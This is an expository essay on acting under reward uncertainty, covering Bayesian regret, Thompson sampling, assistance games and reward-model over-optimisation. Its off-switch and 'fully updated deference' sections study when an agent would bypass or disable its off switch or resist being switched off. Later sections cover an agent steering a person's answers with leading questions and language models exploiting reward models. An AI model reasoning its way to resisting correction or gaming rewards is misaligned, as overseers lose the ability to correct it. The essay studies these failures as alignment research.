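The theoretical guarantees also favour BRMOB. Its bound and FlatOPO's both shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of logged observations, provided the data cover every action. With 50 actions, 50 parameters and 90% confidence, BRMOB's bound is about 48 times smaller. Petrik and colleagues acknowledge that a factor of √d, about 7 here, probably comes from their tighter analysis rather than a better algorithm.

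In simulations with 5 to 100 actions, averaged over 100 runs, BRMOB had the lowest 90% quantile of regret, with the biggest advantage when data were scarce. It performed less well when there were many more actions than parameters. The mean-reward policy performed much better than FlatOPO, and Petrik and colleagues found no value of β that reversed this. All the problems were synthetic, and the posteriors matched the process that generated the data. Petrik and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the mean-reward policy is best for average regret.

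### Does caution count risk twice?

The main objection to all these methods is that utilities can already reflect a dislike of gambling. Suppose the cook learned the guest's utilities from choices between gambles. A value of 5.5 for the omelette then means that the guest finds it as good as a 55% chance of a dish worth 10 and a 45% chance of one worth 0. The guest would therefore prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the dish worth 10 and a 40% chance of the one worth 0 to the omelette. If the guest disliked gambling more, the omelette would have had a higher value, so a cook who also applies CVaR counts that dislike twice.

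Brown and colleagues motivate BROIL with a car that sees an unknown object on the road and should be careful, and a vacuuming robot that sees an unknown pattern on the floor and can be less careful. But an agent that maximises the mean reward already behaves this way if its rewards reflect the stakes. Suppose the object is dangerous with probability 0.05, a collision has a reward of −1,000 and slowing down has a reward of −1. The car slows down, because driving on has an expected reward of −50. If the pattern is a spill with the same probability, spreading it has a reward of −10 and a detour has a reward of −1, the robot drives on, because doing so has an expected reward of only −0.5.

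The objection has less force when the rewards are not utilities in this sense. A designer who writes down numbers, or a person who compares two certain outcomes, has not shown which gambles they would accept. Philosophers disagree about whether utility can have a meaning apart from choices between gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists treat it as only a way to represent preferences, and others as a real quantity such as strength of desire. On the second view, a guest could want the fish with strength 10 and the omelette with strength 5.5 and still reasonably refuse the gamble.

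The cook can account for such a guest by converting the rewards into utilities before averaging. If utility is the square root of the reward, fish has a mean utility of 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90 and the omelette has 2.35, so the cook serves the omelette without needing a separate term for risk. In an MDP, though, the square root of the total return is not a sum of per-step rewards, so planning with R-bar no longer works.

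Another way is to reject expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent can weight the chance of doing better than the worst outcome by less than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, fish is worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. CVaR is a special case in which the weight is zero for probabilities up to 1 − q and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Such agents can plan for a situation and then abandon the plan when that situation arises. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the guest has no appetite and every dish is worth 0, and otherwise the original probabilities apply. A cook with λ = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst 40% decides in advance what to serve if the guest is hungry. The worst 40% of cases are worth 0 whatever the plan, so the cook compares plans by their means and chooses fish. If the guest does arrive hungry, fish scores 3 and the omelette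 5.5, so the cook switches to the omelette. A cook who maximises mean reward would plan to serve fish and then serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility must either change plans in this way or let outcomes that are no longer possible affect present choices.

BROIL is also cautious only about uncertainty in the reward, not about chance in the outcome. If the guest certainly wants fish but the fishmonger delivers only 60% of the time, ordering fish has a value of 6, with no penalty. If the fish is certain to arrive but there is only a 60% chance that the guest wants it, the CVaR over the worst 40% is 0. In both cases the guest has a 60% chance of a meal worth 10. Over 100 dinners, bad deliveries even out, while a mistake about the guest's taste spoils every dinner if the cook gets no feedback. But this difference justifies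 the extra caution only if losing 100 dinners is more than 100 times as bad as losing one.

Irreversible harm is a better reason for caution when the model ends too early to count all the consequences. The cook who maximises mean reward already avoids fish if the reward table includes the harm of an allergic reaction. But a model of a single decision may leave out what the agent could have learned and done later, and a risk penalty can stand in for those lost opportunities. People also use caution to guard against a wrong posterior, but CVaR gives weak protection because the agent computes it from that same posterior. If the posterior gives no probability to reward functions that penalise lava, the worst 5% of cases won't include a penalty for lava either.

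## Deciding whether to ask or explore before acting

So far, the cook has had to choose a dish using only the evidence he already has. A cook who can ask the guest another question, or serve a dish and watch the reaction, has more plans to choose from. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that an agent in an MDP can replace its uncertainty about the reward function with the mean only if it can't learn more about that function.

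### What an answer is worth

Suppose the cook can ask which main dish the guest prefers, and guests name the right one 80% of the time.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of R1 afterwards | Best dish | Its mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 0.56 | 0.86 | fish | 8.57 |
| "Meat" | 0.44 | 0.27 | meat | 7.27 |

Averaged over the two answers, the cook's expected reward after asking is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8. Without asking, it is 6, so the question is worth up to 2. If annoying the guest lowers the reward by 1, the cook should still ask. An answer that is always right would be worth 4, which equals the cook's expected regret when acting on the mean without asking.

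An answer is worth something only if it might change the decision. If guests were right only 55% of the time, the cook would serve fish whatever they said, so asking would be worth nothing. At 60%, the question is worth 0.24, because the answer "meat" would make the odds even and the cook would switch to the omelette. The value also depends on earlier answers. If guests are right 80% of the time, a second question is worth 0.73 after "meat" but nothing after "fish", because even a contradictory answer would then leave fish as the best dish.

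Minimising Bayesian regret still means maximising expected value when the agent can react to evidence, because the benchmark's average value, here 10, doesn't depend on the cook's plan. But the mean-reward policy may no longer be the best plan, since the agent's visit counts now depend on the true reward function. A planner that treats the current R-bar as the true reward function will never give up reward to ask a question, because it assumes it has nothing left to learn.

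The best plan treats the agent's posterior as part of the state. Asking a question is an action that moves the agent from one posterior to another, and each posterior has its own policy that maximises mean reward. When no more evidence can arrive, the agent faces the single-decision problem again and should act on its current R-bar.

### Ten rounds with an untried option

Actions can also provide evidence. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a known option that pays 0.55 and an untried one that always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The untried option has a mean of 0.5, so an agent that acts on the mean takes the known option. It learns nothing about the untried one, so it makes the same choice every round and earns 5.5 in total. An agent that knew what the untried option pays would earn either 10 or 5.5, an average of 7.75, so the Bayesian regret of acting on the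 mean is 2.25.

An agent that tries the unknown option once loses nothing if the reward is 1. If the reward is 0, the agent loses 0.55 and then returns to the known option. Its Bayesian regret is 0.275, however many rounds there are.

| Strategy | Regret over 1 round | Over 10 rounds | Over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the mean in every round | 0.225 | 2.25 | 225 |
| Try the unknown option first | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
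| Thompson sampling | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward minimises Bayesian regret when there is only one round. Over several rounds, it can have higher regret than a policy that explores, because it makes each choice as if no other round followed.

### Thompson sampling

The last row of the table shows a method that Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. Each round, the agent draws one reward function from its posterior, takes the best action for that function, and updates the posterior with what it sees. In the example, the agent tries the unknown option with probability 1/2 each round until it has tried it once.

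*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with noisy rewards. An agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. If it acted on the posterior mean, it would take the first action and probably never return to the third. A common remedy is to pick a random action now and then, but this wastes trials by choosing the second action, which is almost certainly worse than the first, as often as the third, which might be better. Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one, so it takes the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never.

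The method has a guarantee for Bayesian regret summed over rounds. Given the evidence so far, the sampled reward function and the true one have the same distribution, so the best achievable value under the sample equals the true best value on average. The expected regret of a round is then the average amount by which the sampled function overrates the chosen action. That amount shrinks as the agent gathers evidence about the actions it takes, so the agent can't keep making the same high-regret mistake.

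For A actions and T rounds, Russo and Van Roy bound the total regret by a constant times √(A T log T). Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 raises this bound about 14-fold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a seventh. If rewards are linear in d unknown parameters, the bound is of order d√T log T and doesn't depend on the number of actions. The guarantee weakens gradually if the prior is wrong. If the correct prior gives every reward function at most three times the probability that the agent's prior does, the regret is at most three times what it would be if the agent's prior were correct.

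In an MDP with repeated episodes, a posterior sampling agent draws a complete model, with rewards and transitions, from its posterior before each episode and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. This requires solving only one ordinary planning problem per episode. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) prove a Bayesian regret bound of order H√(SAT), ignoring logarithms, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total. Dynamic programming over posteriors would in principle find the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, but Osband and Van Roy describe it as intractable for all but the simplest toy problems.

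An agent using Thompson sampling has to keep the same sample for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states whose last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any time for a reward of 0. The last state has a mean reward of 0, so an agent that acts on the mean leaves at once in every episode and never learns which reward the last state gives. An agent with many episodes ahead does best to walk to the end in the first one. Thompson sampling gets there after two episodes on average. An agent that drew a new sample at every step would walk on with probability 1/2 each time, so with 20 states it would need about half a million episodes to reach the end.

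### Where Thompson sampling does worse than the mean

For a single decision, sampling has no benefit. The cook would draw R1 with probability 0.6 and serve fish, or draw R2 with probability 0.4 and serve meat, for a Bayesian regret of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Serving fish without sampling has a Bayesian regret of 4. Thompson sampling also never serves the omelette, even when R1 and R2 are equally likely, because the omelette isn't the best dish under either.

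Thompson sampling can also do badly over many rounds if the best action takes a long time to find. Suppose one dish is certain to be worth 0.9, and exactly one of 1,000 untried dishes is worth 1, with the others worth 0. Thompson sampling tries the untried dishes one by one until it finds the best. Over 100 dinners its expected regret is about 95, compared with 10 for always serving the known dish, and it falls below that of the known dish only after about 5,000 dinners. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) proposes a variant for such cases and measures discounted regret, which gives early losses more weight than later gains.

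The length of the horizon also matters when the agent starts with logged data. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compare the cautious LCB rule with an optimistic one, which picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. If the log covers every action but one, the optimistic rule tries only the missing action over a short horizon, even when some of the others are known to be good. The cautious rule may never try it. The paper presents an algorithm that does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any horizon. Part of the case for caution comes from the paper's second measure of regret, which compares the agent with the policy that produced the log instead of the best policy.

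### When acting on the mean is enough

A greedy agent acts on its current estimate in every round and explores only by accident. It has the lowest possible Bayesian regret if its actions affect neither the evidence it will see nor its later options. A shopkeeper who learns each evening what customers wanted, whatever was on display, can use the current mean every day. Both conditions are necessary. A cook who will learn a guest's taste tomorrow may want to buy both fish and meat today, because today's shopping limits what the cook can serve. Planning with today's mean would lead the cook to buy only fish.

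Greedy choice can also work when the agent learns only from its own actions. The greedy cook with 100 dinners, who serves fish first, has a total regret of 4, compared with 4.8 for Thompson sampling.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) characterises exactly when a greedy agent succeeds, given a finite list of candidate reward functions. The agent acts on the candidate that best fits the data so far. It fails if the list contains a decoy, which is a wrong candidate where the action that looks best under it pays what the candidate predicts but is not actually the best action. An agent acting on the decoy gets rewards that match the decoy's predictions, so it has no evidence that the decoy is wrong. In the ten-round example, if the untried option pays 1, the candidate under which it pays 0 is a decoy, because the known option pays 0.55 under both candidates.

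If there is a decoy, the agent has some chance, which can be very small, of getting stuck on it forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically, and Slivkins and colleagues show that almost any sensible algorithm would also succeed.

This result does not carry over directly to an agent that averages the candidates. The kitchen contains no decoy, because serving fish or meat immediately shows which candidate is right. But at even odds the omelette has the highest mean, so the mean-reward cook serves it at all 100 dinners, learns nothing and has a total regret of 450. A cook who acted on either candidate would serve fish or meat first and have an expected regret of 5. Averaging can therefore make an agent keep choosing an action it knows is not the best under any candidate.

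Variety in the situations an agent meets can replace deliberate exploration. A doctor who sees very different patients will judge different treatments best for different people, and so will try all of them in the normal course of work. According to Slivkins and colleagues, greedy choice succeeds in such problems if rewards are linear and the situations are diverse enough, but without varying situations it fails for almost all linear reward functions. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) reports that with enough diversity, greedy choice outperforms standard exploring algorithms. It also proposes Greedy-First, which starts greedy and switches to an exploring algorithm only if a test shows that the agent isn't learning enough.

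### Choosing questions for patients

Chajewska and colleagues combined acting on the mean with asking questions in their system for advising on prenatal tests. It repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the patient's mean utilities.
2. Estimate that strategy's expected loss from posterior samples.
3. If the loss is below a threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the posterior with the answer.

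A cook with a threshold of 1.5 starts with an expected loss of 4, which is above the threshold, and so asks. If the answer is "fish", the expected loss falls to 1.43 and the cook stops asking. If the answer is "meat", it falls only to 2.73 and the cook asks again.

In each question, the patient chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. A patient who prefers the certain outcome has a utility above s for it. The value of a question is the mean value of the best strategy after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, minus the mean value of the best strategy now.

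The system has to consider only a few values of s between 0 and 1. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line in the utility of the outcome being asked about. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable s always lies where the lines of two strategies cross. The number of strategies that can be best for some value of that utility is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the search is fast.

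They tested the system on utility functions collected from 51 pregnant women, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and advising the rest. The model had 108 outcomes, with utilities from 0 to 1. The table shows results for two thresholds, and the ranges cover mothers of different ages.

| Measure | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
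| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were enough for the average patient, though at the looser threshold one patient would have lost more than a quarter of the utility scale. The threshold limits the average loss over the posterior, not the loss for each patient. The system usually overestimated the loss, so it rarely stopped too early. The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People make most mistakes near the point where they find both choices equally good, and the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point.

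The test used a small database and a prior that treated the utilities as independent. The system also assumed every answer was exact, although Chajewska and colleagues say that many people answer inconsistently even after training.

The system looks only one question ahead, because considering every sequence of questions would take too long, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only together. If guests name the right dish 55% of the time, one answer is worth nothing to the cook, but two are worth 0.12, since two answers of "meat" would be enough to make the cook switch to the omelette. The cook can use a threshold on the expected loss to tell that there is still something to gain, but not which pair of questions would help.

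### Assistance games

In all these methods, the person only answers or acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player who knows the reward function and wants the robot to learn it. Both players receive the person's reward, and both know that only the person observes θ, the parameter that determines it. Researchers now also call this an assistance game. The robot's posterior over θ contains everything it needs from the past, so the two players' problem reduces to planning over posteriors.

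They apply the model to a robot that first watches a person and then works alone. The robot learns nothing more in the second phase, so the theorem for single decisions applies. They introduce their result as showing that the robot should maximise the mean reward function, but in the theorem itself the robot plans with the mean θ. The two agree if the reward is linear in θ, as in their examples. For nonlinear rewards, such as the heating system's, only maximising the mean reward function is right.

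Their example involves paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who does what is best at that moment makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, plans using the mean, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot can infer that both are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

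In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Expert behaviour is therefore not the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects an expert. The benefit is small in this example, where the total reward averaged over all values of θ rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Teaching helped more clearly in a grid-world test with 500 random reward functions. An expert went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, while a teacher visited each good area. Robots that watched the teacher had lower regret. They did best when they assumed the person's behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between many of the reward functions.

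Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the person acted to teach the robot, the robot interpreted those actions as teaching, and the person received more reward.

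Later work compares assistance with learning a reward function before acting on it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which cites Shah and colleagues on this point, argues that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. If a cook finds ingredients for only one dish in the larder, there is no need to ask the guest anything, but the cook can't find this out in time if all the questions must come before entering the kitchen. An assistant can also start on work that is good under every candidate reward function, and ask when the best action begins to depend on which candidate is correct.

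These advantages depend on a good model of the person. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. A simulated robot with the correct model of how people learn lowered regret for most kinds of learner. A robot that assumed people already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

### The off switch

A person can also provide evidence by stopping the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is unsure of the value U that an action has for a person. It can take the action at once and bypass the person's control, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

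A rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while the better of acting and stopping immediately is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of perfect information for the choice between those two, so it is never negative.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person will prevent the action if it is harmful. The robot gains 2 on average by leaving the switch alone, although it is 90% sure the action is good.

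But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, and a robot that maximises expected value will bypass the switch if e is above about 18%. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it prefers to bypass the switch if the person might wrongly stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

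For a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to let the robot act as U rises. A correction is when the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the person is less reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

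Designers can make a robot too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Deference also depends on what each side can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot and a person each know only part of the situation, the robot may gain by disabling its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot that can see that a bridge is safe may expect that a person who can't see the bridge will sensibly but mistakenly stop the robot.

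### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Suppose the robot in the example can learn from the person's past behaviour whether the action is good. Studying that behaviour and then choosing for itself is worth 9, the same as waiting for a person who never errs. If the person errs even 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 8.89.

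*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, turns this into a general objection. An agent that is uncertain about the reward function can do better by deferring to people, who know which one is right, than by acting on its current beliefs. But a capable agent may also be able to avoid being switched off, learn as much as it can, and then act. An agent that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now.

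According to Arbital, an agent that is still uncertain after seeing all possible evidence treats the mean of the remaining candidate reward functions, R-bar, as a single known utility function. If the agent can already predict what the person will do, the person's attempt to stop it gives it no new information, and the gain from waiting is at most zero. Reward uncertainty then gives an agent that maximises R-bar no reason to accept correction, however spread out its posterior is.

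This does no harm if R-bar leads to good behaviour. It is dangerous when the agent's candidate reward functions or its way of interpreting evidence are wrong, so that the posterior settles on something people don't want. People would then want to correct the agent, but it would already have taken their protests into account in its own mistaken way.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He mainly argues that an agent becomes certain of a very bad utility function only if its prior rules out everything better. The agent in the article's example considers only blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples, a prior that no sensible designer would choose. Russell adds that if the prior excludes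 the true function but includes one that differs by 0.1%, people would probably still be far better off than without the agent's help.

He also argues that continuing to observe is itself an action. If an agent isn't sure whether people would allow it to keep observing, perhaps because observing uses scarce resources, it should announce that it plans to and give them the chance to object. He sees no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless.

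Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops deferring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, the mean at that point will be far from what people value. The article identifies the main disagreement as whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reward uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain, but doesn't find the objection very compelling.

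Russell's first reply is a good argument for broad priors, but it doesn't restore deference. People rarely need to correct an agent that has learned from a good enough prior, and if the prior isn't good enough, the agent's remaining uncertainty won't make it accept correction. The objection therefore seems right about the end of learning, and a designer who wants the agent to remain correctable after that needs a separate mechanism. Uncertainty can still be useful earlier, because an agent with much to learn has a good reason to wait for an answer when asking is the way to learn that loses the least reward.

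### When the agent can bias what it learns

Asking is useful because the answer depends on the truth, but an agent may also be able to influence the answer. According to *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), an agent that updates a probability distribution over values is selecting the values it will come to have. If it judges its plans by the values it will hold afterwards, it may prefer evidence that leads to values that are easy to satisfy.

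Suppose the cook can ask either a neutral question, which the guest answers correctly 80% of the time, or a leading one, "You'd like the fish, wouldn't you?", to which every guest politely says yes. A cook with a sound model of guests learns nothing from that yes. The probability of R1 stays at 0.6, so the leading question is worth 0 and the cook asks the neutral one.

Now suppose the designer has given the cook a fixed rule that treats every answer as 80% reliable, and the cook scores each plan by the reward it will expect after hearing the answer. The neutral question still scores 8. The leading question always leaves the cook believing R1 with probability 0.86, so the cook prefers this plan, which scores 8.57. But the cook has learned nothing and serves fish to everyone, so its Bayesian regret is 4 instead of 2. If the rewards under R2 were twice as large, the same cook would steer guests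 towards meat, because believing R2 would then give the higher score.

Bayes' rule provides a test for this fault. Before the agent asks, the average of its possible later posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present posterior. The neutral question passes, since 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 = 0.6. The leading question fails because it moves the probability to 0.86 every time. To fix the fault, the designer has to make the likelihood of the answer depend on how the cook asked, and have the cook evaluate every plan using its present probabilities for the guest's taste.

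This assumes that the guest had a preference before the cook spoke. If the cook can change what the guest wants, for example by serving a salty starter that makes fish less appealing, the guest has one reward function before the starter and another after it. Bayesian regret is then undefined until the designer chooses which one to use.

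## Checking whether the posterior can be trusted

Every regret figure for the cook so far uses the cook's own probabilities. Serving fish has a Bayesian regret of 4 because the cook gives R2 a probability of 0.4. Suppose that only 30% of the guests who give the same answers actually want fish. Fish then has an average regret of 7, the omelette 4.5 and meat 3. The mean-reward policy picks the worst dish, even though no dish has lower regret than fish under the cook's posterior.

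An error in the posterior doesn't always do harm. If 90% of such guests actually want fish, the cook still serves the right dish, and only the predicted regret is wrong (4 instead of 1). The cook chooses the wrong dish when the error moves the probability past a point where the best dish changes, here 0.55. With only three dishes, the error may well leave the choice unchanged. That is less likely for an agent that searches through thousands of policies, because the search favours policies whose expected reward is too high under the posterior.

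### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

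The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. The expected disappointment is 0.54 if the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced that figure to a faulty simulation.

Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates have a variance of 2, so the highest of the ten is about 1.54 × √2 = 2.2 on average. Half of the variance comes from the errors, so on average half of the highest estimate is also error, and the option that looks best has a true value of only about 1.1.

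A correct posterior mean includes this correction before the agent chooses. Given an estimate x, the mean value of an option here is x/2, so the agent expects 1.1 from the winner and on average gets it. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated measurements of the same option, whereas a posterior mean is right on average over the true values that could have produced the estimates the agent has. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean doesn't bias that mean, because it already takes all the estimates into account.

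Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so in this example the correction improves the forecast but not the choice. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60.

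The correction also depends on the prior, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that it fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one. An agent that thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 multiplies each estimate by 0.8 and expects about 1.7 from an option worth 1.1. A hierarchical model reduces this problem by learning the spread of the true values from the estimates themselves. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors account for 1 of it, the true values have a variance of 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post whose author also wrote a similar paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

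Averaging several unshrunk estimates does not replace shrinkage. With five measurements of each option and independent errors, the option with the highest average looks worth 1.7 but is worth 1.4. If the five measurements share the same error, the figures are 2.2 and 1.1, as with a single measurement. An agent that averages five learned reward functions and treats the result as R-bar faces the same problem, because the average is a posterior mean only if the five are draws from the posterior.

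### What wrong probabilities can cost

The bound that Russo and Van Roy give for Thompson sampling with a wrong prior holds for any policy. Let p(R) be the probability the agent gives to a reward function and q(R) the correct one. Then

average regret under q ≤ (largest value of q(R)/p(R)) × average regret under p

The bound holds because regret is never negative, so replacing each ratio q(R)/p(R) with the largest one cannot lower the average. For the cook who believes 0.6 when the correct figure is 0.3, the ratios are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The bound is 1.75 × 4 = 7, which equals the actual regret because fish loses only under R2, where the ratio is largest.

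The same argument works for posteriors, where the ratio can be much larger. Suppose a guest says "fish" ten times. The cook started at even odds and treats each answer as fresh evidence that multiplies the odds of R1 by 1.5, so the probability of R1 rises to 0.98 and the predicted regret falls to 0.17. But nine of the answers only repeated the first, so the correct probability is still 0.6 and the actual regret is 4, over 23 times the prediction. Fish is still the right choice, but the cook no longer sees a reason to ask a better question.

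The bound is useless if the agent assigns probability 0 to a reward function that could be the true one, since the ratio is then infinite. More evidence can't fix this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

### Missing candidates and missing features

If the true reward function is not among an agent's candidates, the agent can become nearly certain of a wrong one. Suppose the guest is a vegetarian, for whom fish and meat are worth −20 and the omelette 8, and the cook considers only R1 and R2. Asked to choose between fish and meat, the guest answers at random. The cook assumes that guests name the right dish 80% of the time, so each answer shifts the odds between R1 and R2 by a factor of 4. 100 answers could easily split 55 for fish and 45 for meat. The 10 extra answers for fish would put the cook's odds of R1 at 4¹⁰, about a million to one, and the cook would serve fish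 with a predicted regret of 0.00001 and an actual regret of 28.

Both of the cook's candidates predict a split of about 80 to 20, so the observed split of 55 to 45 was a sign that neither fits. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so the cook has to check separately whether either fits the evidence.

Sometimes there is no such warning because a feature never varied in the evidence, as with the robot that had never seen lava. Suppose its prior for the reward of crossing a lava cell is uniform between −1 and 1, and it believes a shortcut through one such cell saves 0.1. The evidence doesn't change this prior, so lava has a mean reward of 0 and the mean-reward policy takes the shortcut.

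The robot's predicted regret is 0.20, twice what the shortcut saves, which should prompt its designer to ask about lava. A robot whose reward functions have no term for lava takes the same shortcut with a predicted regret of 0, so its designer has no such reason to ask. If the true reward for lava is −1, both robots lose 0.9. It therefore seems better to keep an unfamiliar feature in the model with a wide prior than to leave it out.

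Even with the right candidate rewards, an agent that maximises their average may give nothing to something people might value. Armstrong and other writers on LessWrong have discussed when this happens, which depends largely on whether returns diminish. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between vegetables and flowers, and its owner cares only about vegetables (probability 0.6) or only about flowers (0.4). If each hour adds the same reward, the robot spends all ten on vegetables. If the reward is the square root of the hours spent on what the owner cares about, it spends 6.9 hours on vegetables and 3.1 on flowers.

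Diminishing returns help less when the neglected candidate is improbable. If the candidate that values flowers has a probability of 0.01, the robot gives them four seconds when the reward is the square root of the hours and six minutes when it is the logarithm. The result depends on how bad complete neglect would be, and the evidence may contain little information about that, since few people demonstrate what happens when they neglect something they value. With any of these curves, the robot gives no time to something that no candidate values.

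### Reward models that language models learn to exploit

Training language models on human preferences offers a large-scale test of these problems. Developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers with high estimated rewards, so the optimiser's curse applies. Beyond some point, further optimisation raises the score but lowers the quality of the answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

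In 2023, two teams tested whether several reward models would work better than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

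In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. When the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed 20 times that weight to prevent over-optimisation, and the result was noticeably worse.

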